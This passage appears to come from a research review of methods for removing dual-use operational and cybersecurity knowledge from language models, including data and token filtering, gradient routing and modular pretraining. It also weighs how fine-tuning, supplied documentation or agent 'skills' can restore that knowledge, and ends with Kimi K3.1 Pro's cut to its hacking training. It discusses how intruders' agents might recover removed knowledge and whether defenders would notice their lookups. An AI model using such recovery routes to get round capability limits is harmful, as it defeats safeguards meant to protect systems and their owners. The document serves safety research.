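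The classifier would then have to do more of the filtering, but this would take little computing power compared with training. In *Deep Ignorance*, classifying the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the blocklist had flagged took about 0.2% of the training computation, so classifying all pretraining documents would take around 2.6% if the flagged ones were of average length. Mixed documents are a harder problem. The instructions for a software library may have ten pages on how to program with it and one line giving its default port. Source code often states such defaults too, because the program needs them to run. A filter for whole documents has to either keep that line or remove all ten pages.

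O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". They propose this to explain why their results differed from those of other researchers, who found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. If this hypothesis is right, filtering is less likely to suppress knowledge of common default ports, which are precise but appear in a very large number of documents.

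The protein results support this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those families, so training on the other families did little to make up for the missing data. In much of system administration, knowledge does carry over, because conventions exist so that someone who knows one system can use the next.

### What the errors add up to

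In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 2% are targets. The classifier catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other documents.

targets removed = 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 18,000

benign documents removed = 1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49,000

The filter deletes 67,000 documents, 73% of them benign, and leaves 2,000 targets in the corpus. It deletes so many benign documents, even though the classifier isn't especially bad, because they outnumber targets 49 to 1. At that ratio, even a low false positive rate deletes more benign documents than there are targets to delete.

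The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target papers in a test set, but when the set included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The proportion must have been lower in the actual corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also built a version of the filter that removed a document only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.5 of being a target. This version deleted 0.94% of pretraining documents, while the blocklist alone deleted 8.42%. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the blocklist's deletions were false alarms. The extra deletions hardly hurt the models, and EleutherAI concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

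That conclusion may not hold for system administration, because false alarms are concentrated among documents that resemble the targets. Suppose 70,000 of the benign documents in the hypothetical corpus are about other kinds of computing. If nearly all the false alarms were among them, the filter would delete about 70% of them, even though its overall error rate would still be 5%. A model can do without some news reports about the pandemic, but an engineering assistant would be much less useful if it lost most of its training documents on networks and databases.

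The classifier leaves 2,000 targets in the corpus. If it misses documents at random, a fact that appears in only one document has a 10% chance of staying. A fact that appears in 500 documents will still be in about 50 of them, and the chance that the filter removes every copy is practically zero. Even with the 98% recall of the biology blocklist, about ten copies would remain. Filtering is therefore least likely to remove the defaults that every administrator knows. It would do better with the settings of obscure programs, which few documents mention.

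Fine-tuning on public manuals could then restore what the filter did remove. In this respect, system administration is less like dangerous biology than like the subject of the protein study, where most of the removed data was public and recovery was easy.

A better classifier would reduce the 49,000 false alarms and the 2,000 misses, but the filter would still remove the 18,000 documents that it correctly identifies. Here those would be the manuals and forum answers that explain how to get a broken server running again, whereas few users of a general assistant will ever need the papers removed in the biology experiments.

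## Finer cuts: filtering single tokens and confining knowledge to removable parameters

A filter that removes whole documents cannot delete one sensitive line from a manual and keep the rest. A developer could instead filter out only the sensitive words, or train on everything but confine the unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters and delete those parameters afterwards.

### Labelling single tokens

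In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge, especially biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

They first identified the medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One language model described every feature in words, and another picked out the 600 medical ones. They labeled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or if it activated one at any strength and was next to a token already labeled medical. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

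Running this procedure over a full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a classifier that needs little compute on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. The document classifier they built for comparison reached 0.941, so token filtering did not start with better labels.

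The researchers then filtered the tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text as context but does not train the model to predict them. This keeps the text coherent, though the model may still learn something about medical words from that context. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which prevents this learning but leaves gaps in the text.

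### What token filtering achieved

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

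slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The exact value of 7,000 is doubtful, however, because the researchers seem to have extended the trend beyond any model they trained. Training compute for such models grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters.

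On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance regardless of the filtering method, so the methods differ much less on these exams than in the slowdowns. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. When the models wrote out their answers, those with token filtering did far worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering. Some answers were obvious nonsense ("Bone cysts are a type of bacteria"), but others were fluent and false.

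To see how easily the knowledge returned, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with token removal needed about 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as those treated with the unlearning method RMU. Loss masking required 3 times as many as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times. For every method, recovery took a smaller share of the original training compute as models grew, but this share shrank fastest for RMU.

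Even a small rise in the labelling error rate, produced by flipping labels at random, made token filtering much less effective. Removing more tokens helped, because larger models could still learn most of the benign knowledge from the remaining text. The classifier worked almost as well when trained on coarser labels, with each token taking the label of the sentence or document around it.

Filtering also affects what a developer can teach the model later. A model trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. But filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed field. A developer might struggle to train such a model to answer some questions about that field and refuse others.

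### Gradient routing

Unwanted text that a filter misses still trains the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can tolerate such misses. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the example change that part of the network, and a value of 0 blocks the change. The developer can therefore choose where the model stores what it learns from each kind of text.

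One of their experiments shows why this might work even with incomplete labels. While training a model with 303 million parameters, they routed a single token, "California", to one position in the model's activations. After training, that position was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once part of a network specialises in something, it also tends to pick up related material that nobody labelled.

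*Gradient Routing* removes knowledge by adding extra neurons to a model, routing the unwanted examples to those neurons during training, and then deleting the neurons. The method was tested on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labeled, the method removed more knowledge than filtering did. According to a post about the paper, this was still true after retraining on 64 of the forget stories. However, the model predicted the other stories less well than models treated with filtering or RMU.

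### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training text as follows:

| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved ones only |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
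| Unlabelled | All | All |

The step in the middle row trains the model to work without the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which also altered the gradients for other parameters and still let some unwanted knowledge through. The new method blocks the changes to the parameters themselves, in all layers.

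The first test used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much the model learned from it outside the reserved parameters:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, or about 144 million tokens, a 64-million-parameter model ended up no better at Spanish than an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But two languages are far easier to tell apart than two kinds of computing text.

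The second test came closer to real conditions. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared the method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means an ordinary model could do equally well with 38% less compute.

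| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95–96 | 7 | −10 |
| Stricter filter | 95–96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the saved compute went to training on more articles about other subjects. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology, with a slowdown of about 100, against 20 to 25 for the filters. But it did much more damage to the neighbouring subjects than the simple biology filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that their method is still the better trade-off, because it removed more biology at any given level of other knowledge. They concede that filtering might be practical in a case like this one, though they expect larger models to learn more from the few examples a filter misses.

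Selective Gradient Masking resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering. When fine-tuned on a mixture of biology and other text, the model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge within 50 steps. The model trained with the biology filter took 325 steps, while the one trained with the stricter filter and the one trained with Selective Gradient Masking each took 350. Those 350 steps included 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training data.

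Its main advantage over filtering is therefore that it tolerates missed labels. In the bilingual experiments, filtering matched its removal of Spanish only when the labels caught every Spanish text, but filtering generally preserved English better. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept. Their models were tiny by current standards, and they measured only how well the models predicted text. They repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military topics and found a similar pattern, but did not try cybersecurity.

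### Two models from one training run

The model keeps the unwanted knowledge until the developer deletes the reserved parameters, so one training run can produce a full model for vetted users and a reduced model for everyone else. This is attractive for system administration, where people use the same knowledge to repair systems and to break into them. Developers could use identity checks to decide who gets the full version.

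However, the full model has to be good at the subject, and strict masking makes it worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, text labelled as biology could change only one in 32 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more neurons and let biology text change some shared parameters as well. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%, meaning the reduced model retained more biology knowledge.

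Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea further at the software company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives every layer a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the input to the layer and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a sensitive subject always changes that subject's module, but changes the core only some of the time. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of knowledge, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

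The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. With a subject's module off, the model predicted text on that subject about as badly as a model trained on filtered data. With the module on, its predictions were close to an ordinary model's, and turning on several modules at once did not make them worse. Results were similar across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

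The trade-off between the two versions remained. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a special topic could change the core. They measured the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well. When such text never changed the core, the ratio was 0.88 with the relevant module on and 0.69 with it off. When the text always changed the core, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

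Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM with half of the labels missing. With all the modules off, models with 400 million parameters had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. That is a clear improvement, but the models still predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. They suspect that in small models much of this ability is general knowledge of language, which would explain why the gap widens with size.

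The fine-tuning test was also mild, using only about half a million tokens per subject. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning with more data or compute would recover some of the knowledge in either case. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

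Token filtering could also produce two models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release the filtered model to the public and train the missing knowledge back into a version for trusted users. They expect this retraining to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. It would presumably cost an attacker less where public manuals contain the missing text.

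### What configuration facts would require

All of these methods need labels for the unwanted knowledge. A default setting should be easier to label by token than by document, because it is often only a few words long. But a number such as 80 can be a port or a percentage, so the classifier would depend heavily on context. Rathi and Radford warn that sparse autoencoders may lack suitable features for harder subjects, although their results with coarse labels suggest a workaround. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can still program after tokens are removed from the source code it trains on.

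Troubleshooting routines would be harder to label than facts. Rathi and Radford use a classifier to find tokens that contain medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that tokens without such knowledge may also contribute to a capability. In a forum thread about a broken server, the useful part may be the order in which somebody checked things, which no single token expresses.

Gradient routing can work with missing labels, but the tests described here left them out at random. A real classifier for operational knowledge would probably make systematic mistakes, such as flagging defaults in manuals but missing the same defaults in source code. The module might then never learn to absorb the code. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of pretraining with a detachable branch for unsafe knowledge, reports that such knowledge is "poorly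 isolated" unless the training explicitly controls the separation.

Absorption could also remove knowledge that should be kept. If labelling "California" also draws "Texas" into the reserved parameters, labelling default ports may draw in ordinary networking, and deleting those parameters would remove both. This effect may partly explain the 38% penalty on subjects close to biology.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise approach that gives each source, such as one Wikipedia article, its own combination of removable neurons. Turning off that combination removes what the model learned only from that source but keeps knowledge shared with other sources. A common default setting would presumably count as shared knowledge and stay.

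Even perfect labels would not help if the model needed the same knowledge for both wanted and unwanted tasks. Rathi and Radford say filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer cares more about what the model does than what it knows. Roland and colleagues write that when abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

The cybersecurity module is the closest any of these experiments came to system administration, since its training text included papers on operating systems and networking. But these were academic papers, already sorted by subject. One sentence illustrating the module's knowledge is about attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify its inputs. Web pages and all code except Lisp counted as general text, so anything the model learned from them about configuring a server could go into the core.

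## What a model can look up instead of remembering

Every method described so far changes what a model stores in its parameters. A model also uses information in its prompt, which includes the user's question and any text that software adds, such as a search result, a manual page or the contents of a file on the machine. This information requires no training, but it is available only while the text is in the prompt, whereas knowledge learned in training stays until someone changes the parameters.

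Suppose a model no longer knows a database's default port. If asked for it, the model can only guess. But if the prompt includes the manual page that lists the port, the model will answer correctly, provided it can still read.

### The argument that unlearning cannot regulate supplied text

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general objection to relying on unlearning to stop a model from helping with something harmful. Language models can do a task from a description in the prompt without having trained on it, which is called in-context learning. The paper does not object to the original use of unlearning, which was to withdraw someone's personal data from a model.

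Let M be the original model, X the unwanted knowledge and M′ the model after unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can find a prompt for which

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X)

Given the right text in its prompt, an unlearned model responds much as the original would have. This is called "ununlearning", and it applies even to a model that never saw the unwanted material. No unlearning method can remove material more completely than never training on it, so neither a better method nor a perfect data filter would prevent ununlearning.

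Shumailov and colleagues give a toy example in which concepts are built from a few basic features. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who removes "tiger" leaves all of its features in the model, because removing "big" and "striped" would also damage the concept of a zebra. A user can then describe a tiger under another name, and the model will still reason about it well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They concede that such filters have limits too, since the harm in a request can depend on its context.

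A model can't work out a default port number from anything else it knows, but a user can supply it in one line. Server repair routines are more like the tiger example, since a model might work them out from general knowledge of computers.

### Testing models with the answer in the prompt

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues ran one on the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose training data they had filtered for dangerous biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers from WMDP's biology forget set. Experts were supposed to know the answers without the abstracts, while laypeople were supposed to find the questions hard without the abstracts and trivial with them. They tested the models both "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

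The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. Models treated with circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on unwanted text, often failed to answer even when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering therefore made up for a weakness of filtering alone. It did not protect against someone who can change the parameters, because after fine-tuning on the removed subject, every model could use the abstracts, including those with both defences.

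The questions were deliberately easy, so the test shows that a filtered model can read a fact off a page, which is most of what anyone needs for default settings. It doesn't show that the model can assemble a dangerous plan from many papers.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that search tools may make filtering less effective wherever harmful information is easy to find, and that developers need several layers of defence. They add that a model with a search tool probably gives little extra help in such cases, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is less reassuring for an agent that searches, reads and then acts for hours, because much of its help comes from doing the work. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' parameters private, since they could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge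 only for trusted users. This would achieve little for system administration, because untrusted users can read the manuals on the web.

A later experiment found that unlearning often does make models worse at using text supplied in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to two small open-weight models and tested them on TOFU's invented authors, using prompts that included a passage containing the answer. On Gemma-2B-IT, the methods lowered performance by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference brought it close to zero. In one case, the passage gave the answer almost word for word, but the RMU model replied with a string of repeated syllables.

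So the approximation in *UnUnlearning* can fail for real unlearning methods, though it holds up well for filtering. Peng and colleagues regard the failure as a defect. They have in mind material such as copyrighted books and personal records, which a model should not memorise but which a user may legitimately paste into a prompt. Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective:

total loss = −λ₁ × (loss on the forget set) + λ₂ × (loss on the retain set) + λ₃ × (difference from the original model when the prompt contains the fact)

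The last term compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next token, and grows as those probabilities diverge. The three λs set the weights. Another language model scored the results on a scale from 0 to 1. With the passage in the prompt, the average score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 for Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 for Qwen3-8B. Without the passage, the models' recall of the facts changed by only two or three percentage points.

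This isn't clearly an improvement for dual-use knowledge. A model unlearned without the third term may be unable to use a database's manual even when an engineer pastes it in. With the term, the model can use the manual, whether it is helping the engineer or running as an intruder's agent. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with computing facts, but there is no obvious way for such a term to help the engineer without also helping the intruder.

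### Facts that the machine itself holds

Vendors publish most operational facts because customers need them to run the software. Many programs also install their own documentation, and their configuration files contain the current settings. An agent with a terminal can therefore often look up facts it does not remember.

An agent may get a more accurate answer by reading a configuration file than by relying on memory, because the file has the actual value and the model may remember only the default. A careful engineer would check the file even when fairly sure of the answer. The permissions of the agent's account determine whether it can open the file, and removing knowledge from the model doesn't affect those permissions.

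Looking things up still takes some knowledge. The agent has to realise that a setting matters, guess roughly what kind of document describes it, and recognise the answer. This knowledge is part of the general skill that removal is least likely to affect.

### How much documentation helps engineers

Engineers may lose little when a developer removes facts from a model if the model can look them up in documentation. The best evidence comes from infrastructure as code, in which engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in text files and a tool, such as the widely used Terraform, sets them up. Terraform files depend on exact names, because each type of cloud resource has its own settings and Terraform rejects any that do not exist.

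In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 457 requests for Terraform files. They ran it once from memory and once with the five passages of official documentation that best matched each request. They then arranged the documentation as a network linking each resource to its settings, and used the network to choose what to put in the prompt. A file counted as a success if Terraform accepted it and it met the request.

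Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, used 186 updated tasks from the same benchmark and let the models search the documentation as they worked. The study included Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open-weight model. In the table, the last column is the share of failures that documentation eliminated:

(success with − success without) / (100 − success without)

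| Study | Model and type of documentation | Success without (%) | Success with (%) | Failures eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov and colleagues | GPT-4o, matching passages | 27.1 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Nekrasov and colleagues | GPT-4o, best network version | 27.1 | 62.6 | 49 |
| Jouini | GPT-4o, search tool | 41.4 | 70.4 | 49 |
| Jouini | Qwen 7B, same search tool | 14.0 | 42.5 | 33 |
| Jouini | Qwen 7B, best search tool | 14.0 | 45.7 | 37 |

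Documentation eliminated between a third and a half of the failures. GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, scored 62.4% in Jouini's tests without documentation. GPT-4o scored higher with documentation, but the difference is within the margin of error.

In the experiments of Nekrasov and colleagues, documentation helped the model follow Terraform's rules but did little to help it produce what the user wanted. Supplying the matching passages cut factual errors, such as settings that do not exist, by about three quarters. But among the files that Terraform accepted, the share that met the request was 73% without documentation and between 73% and 75% with it.

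Jouini found something similar after letting GPT-4o correct its own mistakes. Of the 14 files that Terraform accepted but that still broke the task's rules, 11 passed once the model was given the rules. Many had failed over arbitrary names that weren't in the request. Engineers' workplaces have many such conventions, which public training data wouldn't contain anyway.

The small model also kept inventing names for settings. After several rounds of search and correction, this accounted for 27 of its 69 remaining failures, compared with 2 of 29 for GPT-4o. Jouini attributes this to error messages that identify the wrong name without giving the right one, so a model that doesn't already know the right name can't correct the mistake. This is the clearest sign in either study that stored knowledge still matters when documentation is available.

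GPT-4o was 27 points ahead of Qwen 7B without documentation and 28 points ahead when both had the same search tool. If the small model had lacked only facts, the tool should have narrowed the gap. A small model also lacks general skill, so it is a poor stand-in for a large model that has lost only its operational facts.

Other results are less favourable to documentation. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) tested seven models from 2025 and earlier on 100 tasks that involved editing existing infrastructure code. Models that failed a task got a second attempt with error messages, either with or without pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. When the messages were brief, the documentation raised the success rate of four models, left two unchanged and lowered one. When the messages were detailed, it helped two models and hurt five, with GPT-4.1 falling from 48% to 26%.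 Detailed messages often contained the expected values, so the models had less to gain from the extra pages and could still be confused by them.

The benefit of looking up a fact also seems to depend on how common the fact is. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) sorted commands for the Amazon and Microsoft clouds by how often they occur. Documentation greatly improved code that used rare commands, but irrelevant pages could make code that used common ones worse. The remedy was to look up a command only if it was missing from an index of known commands or the model had little confidence in it. A model that has lost common defaults would have to look up far more, and this remedy would work badly if unlearning had left the model confident in made-up values.

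None of these studies removed anything from a model. The loss that matters to engineers is

(success of the original model with documentation) − (success of the reduced model with documentation)

and nobody appears to have measured it for system administration. The published gains show that documentation supplies much of what a model does not know, but a model might make worse use of it after unlearning, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

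### Supplying the routines as well as the facts

Text in the prompt can also contain procedures. Companies that make AI agents now support "skills", folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such guides on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Guides written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose by 18.9 points on the cybersecurity tasks, of which there were only seven, and by 11.6 points on the software engineering tasks. The researchers suggest that guides help most in fields that are rare in training data. If so, a model that no longer knew administrative procedures might gain more from a guide than current models do.

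Guides that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 12 points in the three combinations tested. Some guides presented errors as fact, and the agent never found some of them again. An agent evidently can't fill a gap in its knowledge just by writing down what it already believes. Practice may help, though. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a generic guide. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 60.7% on SkillsBench with the resulting guides, 56.4% with guides written by people, 45.5% with no guide and 42.9% with self-written guides.

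Real agents also have to find the right guide. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the SkillsBench guides come close to spelling out the solutions. They collected about 34,000 public guides and made the test harder in stages. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Guides available to the agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4 |
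| The right ones, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4 |
| The right ones, to use or ignore | 51.2 |
| The right ones mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 |
| Whatever it finds in a collection that includes the right ones | 40.1 |
| Whatever it finds in a collection without them | 38.4 |

In the last condition, two open-weight models did slightly worse than with no guides. The agent's best search method put 65.5% of the right guides in its top five results, compared with 26.6% for keyword search alone. Public knowledge can evidently be of little use to an agent that does not find or recognise it.

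Liu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Its success rate rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it could first find guides from elsewhere and adapt them to the task. The agent had a terminal in both conditions, so it could already learn from the machine without the guides.

### What removal could still achieve

Removing operational knowledge from a model could be useful even if the model can still look it up. Removal might make an intruder's agent slower, less reliable or easier to notice, or unable to do the work without an internet connection. Each of these changes would also affect engineers who use the model.

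The evidence on speed comes only from ordinary models, not from models that had lost their knowledge. In Jouini's tests, Qwen 7B averaged 42 seconds per task from memory and 36 seconds with the better search tool, so looking things up did not slow it down. Repeated rounds of correction raised the average to 203 seconds. In the study by Nekrasov and colleagues, adding the matching passages made the average prompt eight times as long, which raises the cost of each request, but at 1,400 tokens the prompt was still short.

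Errors may matter more, because they add up over a long task. If an agent with intact knowledge gets each step right 95% of the time and an agent that has to look things up manages 90%, their chances of completing 20 steps without a mistake are

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

0.90^20 ≈ 12%

These rates are invented, and real agents can often notice a mistake and try again. Failed searches and misread documentation occur in the experiments above, but none of those experiments shows how many more errors removing the knowledge would cause.

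Defenders could also see the lookups. An agent that remembers a file's location can go straight to it, while one that doesn't has to run extra commands or fetch pages, each of which may leave a record. A company that hosts the model can also monitor the documents passing through the prompt. However, the lookups would resemble an administrator's ordinary work, as other living-off-the-land techniques do. No study seems to have measured whether removing the knowledge leads to more lookups, or whether defenders would notice the extra ones.

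Without an internet connection, an agent has only its memory and the documents stored within reach. Small installations often leave out the manuals, so removing a model's operational knowledge could matter there. But someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can store the manuals beside it, which takes very little space. Engineers on isolated networks, such as those in some factories, could do the same if they knew in advance which manuals they would need. Nobody appears to have tested under these conditions a model whose operational knowledge has been removed. The closest figures come from the Terraform studies, where ordinary models without documentation failed 38% to 86% of the tasks.

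## Released models whose developers held back cyber training

Most of the removal experiments used small research models, and their results may not carry over to commercial models. In 2026 two companies limited cybersecurity training in large commercial models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, removed security-related data from the later training of an open-weight model. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of some of its Claude models, which it offers only as a hosted service. Both companies were worried about hacking, and neither has reported trying to remove knowledge of default settings or service layouts.

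### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to the launch post on the Kimi blog, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the company's open-weight model from July. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

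*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security-related texts scattered through the mid-training data and security tasks mixed in with the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

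Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using its own test. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel or Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. Working as an agent, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the attacker chooses while the usual protections are on. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports the scores of K3 and a rival open model from DeepSeek.

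| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks solved if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 | 19 |

The last column is a fairly safe inference, because all four percentages are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce, which would be a strange coincidence if the test were much larger. With 21 tasks, the model managed two fewer exploits without the removed data. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much, in that direction, about one time in three, so the effect of the removal could be anywhere from zero to considerably more than 9.5 points. The increase from K3 is far too large to be due to chance.

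If we take the scores at face value, the removal undid only a small part of the progress since K3:

share of the gain kept = (81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 83%

General coding practice, which Moonshot kept, probably accounts for much of that 83%. Some of it may come from security material that the company failed to recognise. A model that learns to find out why a program crashes also learns much of what it needs to write exploits, so it isn't obvious whether such tasks count as general coding or security material.

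The comparison doesn't test filtering from the start of pretraining. K3.1 Pro began as Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks and had learned whatever it did about servers and their defaults before Moonshot removed anything. It is unclear whether Moonshot repeated K3's mid-training on the cleaned data or added a new round. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on security material.

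### What the removal cost in ordinary work

K3.1 Pro is still good at engineering. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

None of these numbers measures how much the removal hurt K3.1 Pro's performance on benign tasks. Measuring that would require a benign score for the version trained without the removal, and Moonshot does not appear to have published one. K3 is not a suitable baseline, because K3.1 Pro had so much more reinforcement learning that it could have improved overall even if the removal did real damage. The comparison with other companies' models is also rough. Maier notes that Moonshot ran its model at maximum effort, mostly inside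 Anthropic's Claude Code software, and took competitors' scores from a mix of leaderboards, company documents and its own runs.

Moonshot could have published the missing score with little extra work, since it had both versions and had already run one test on each. A before-and-after result on Terminal-Bench would be the best public evidence so far on whether a developer can remove security data from a large model without making it worse at command-line work.

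No outside group seems to have published a cyber test of K3.1 Pro either. The closest is a test of its predecessor, K3, by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and made some progress on many of the flaws, but it never ran code of its choice. The most capable models did so on about 20 of them.

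K3 did achieve this on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, so those tasks are probably easier, perhaps because of the hint or the three attempts. A harder test might show a larger difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions, since one of them could have gained only two more tasks on Moonshot's test.

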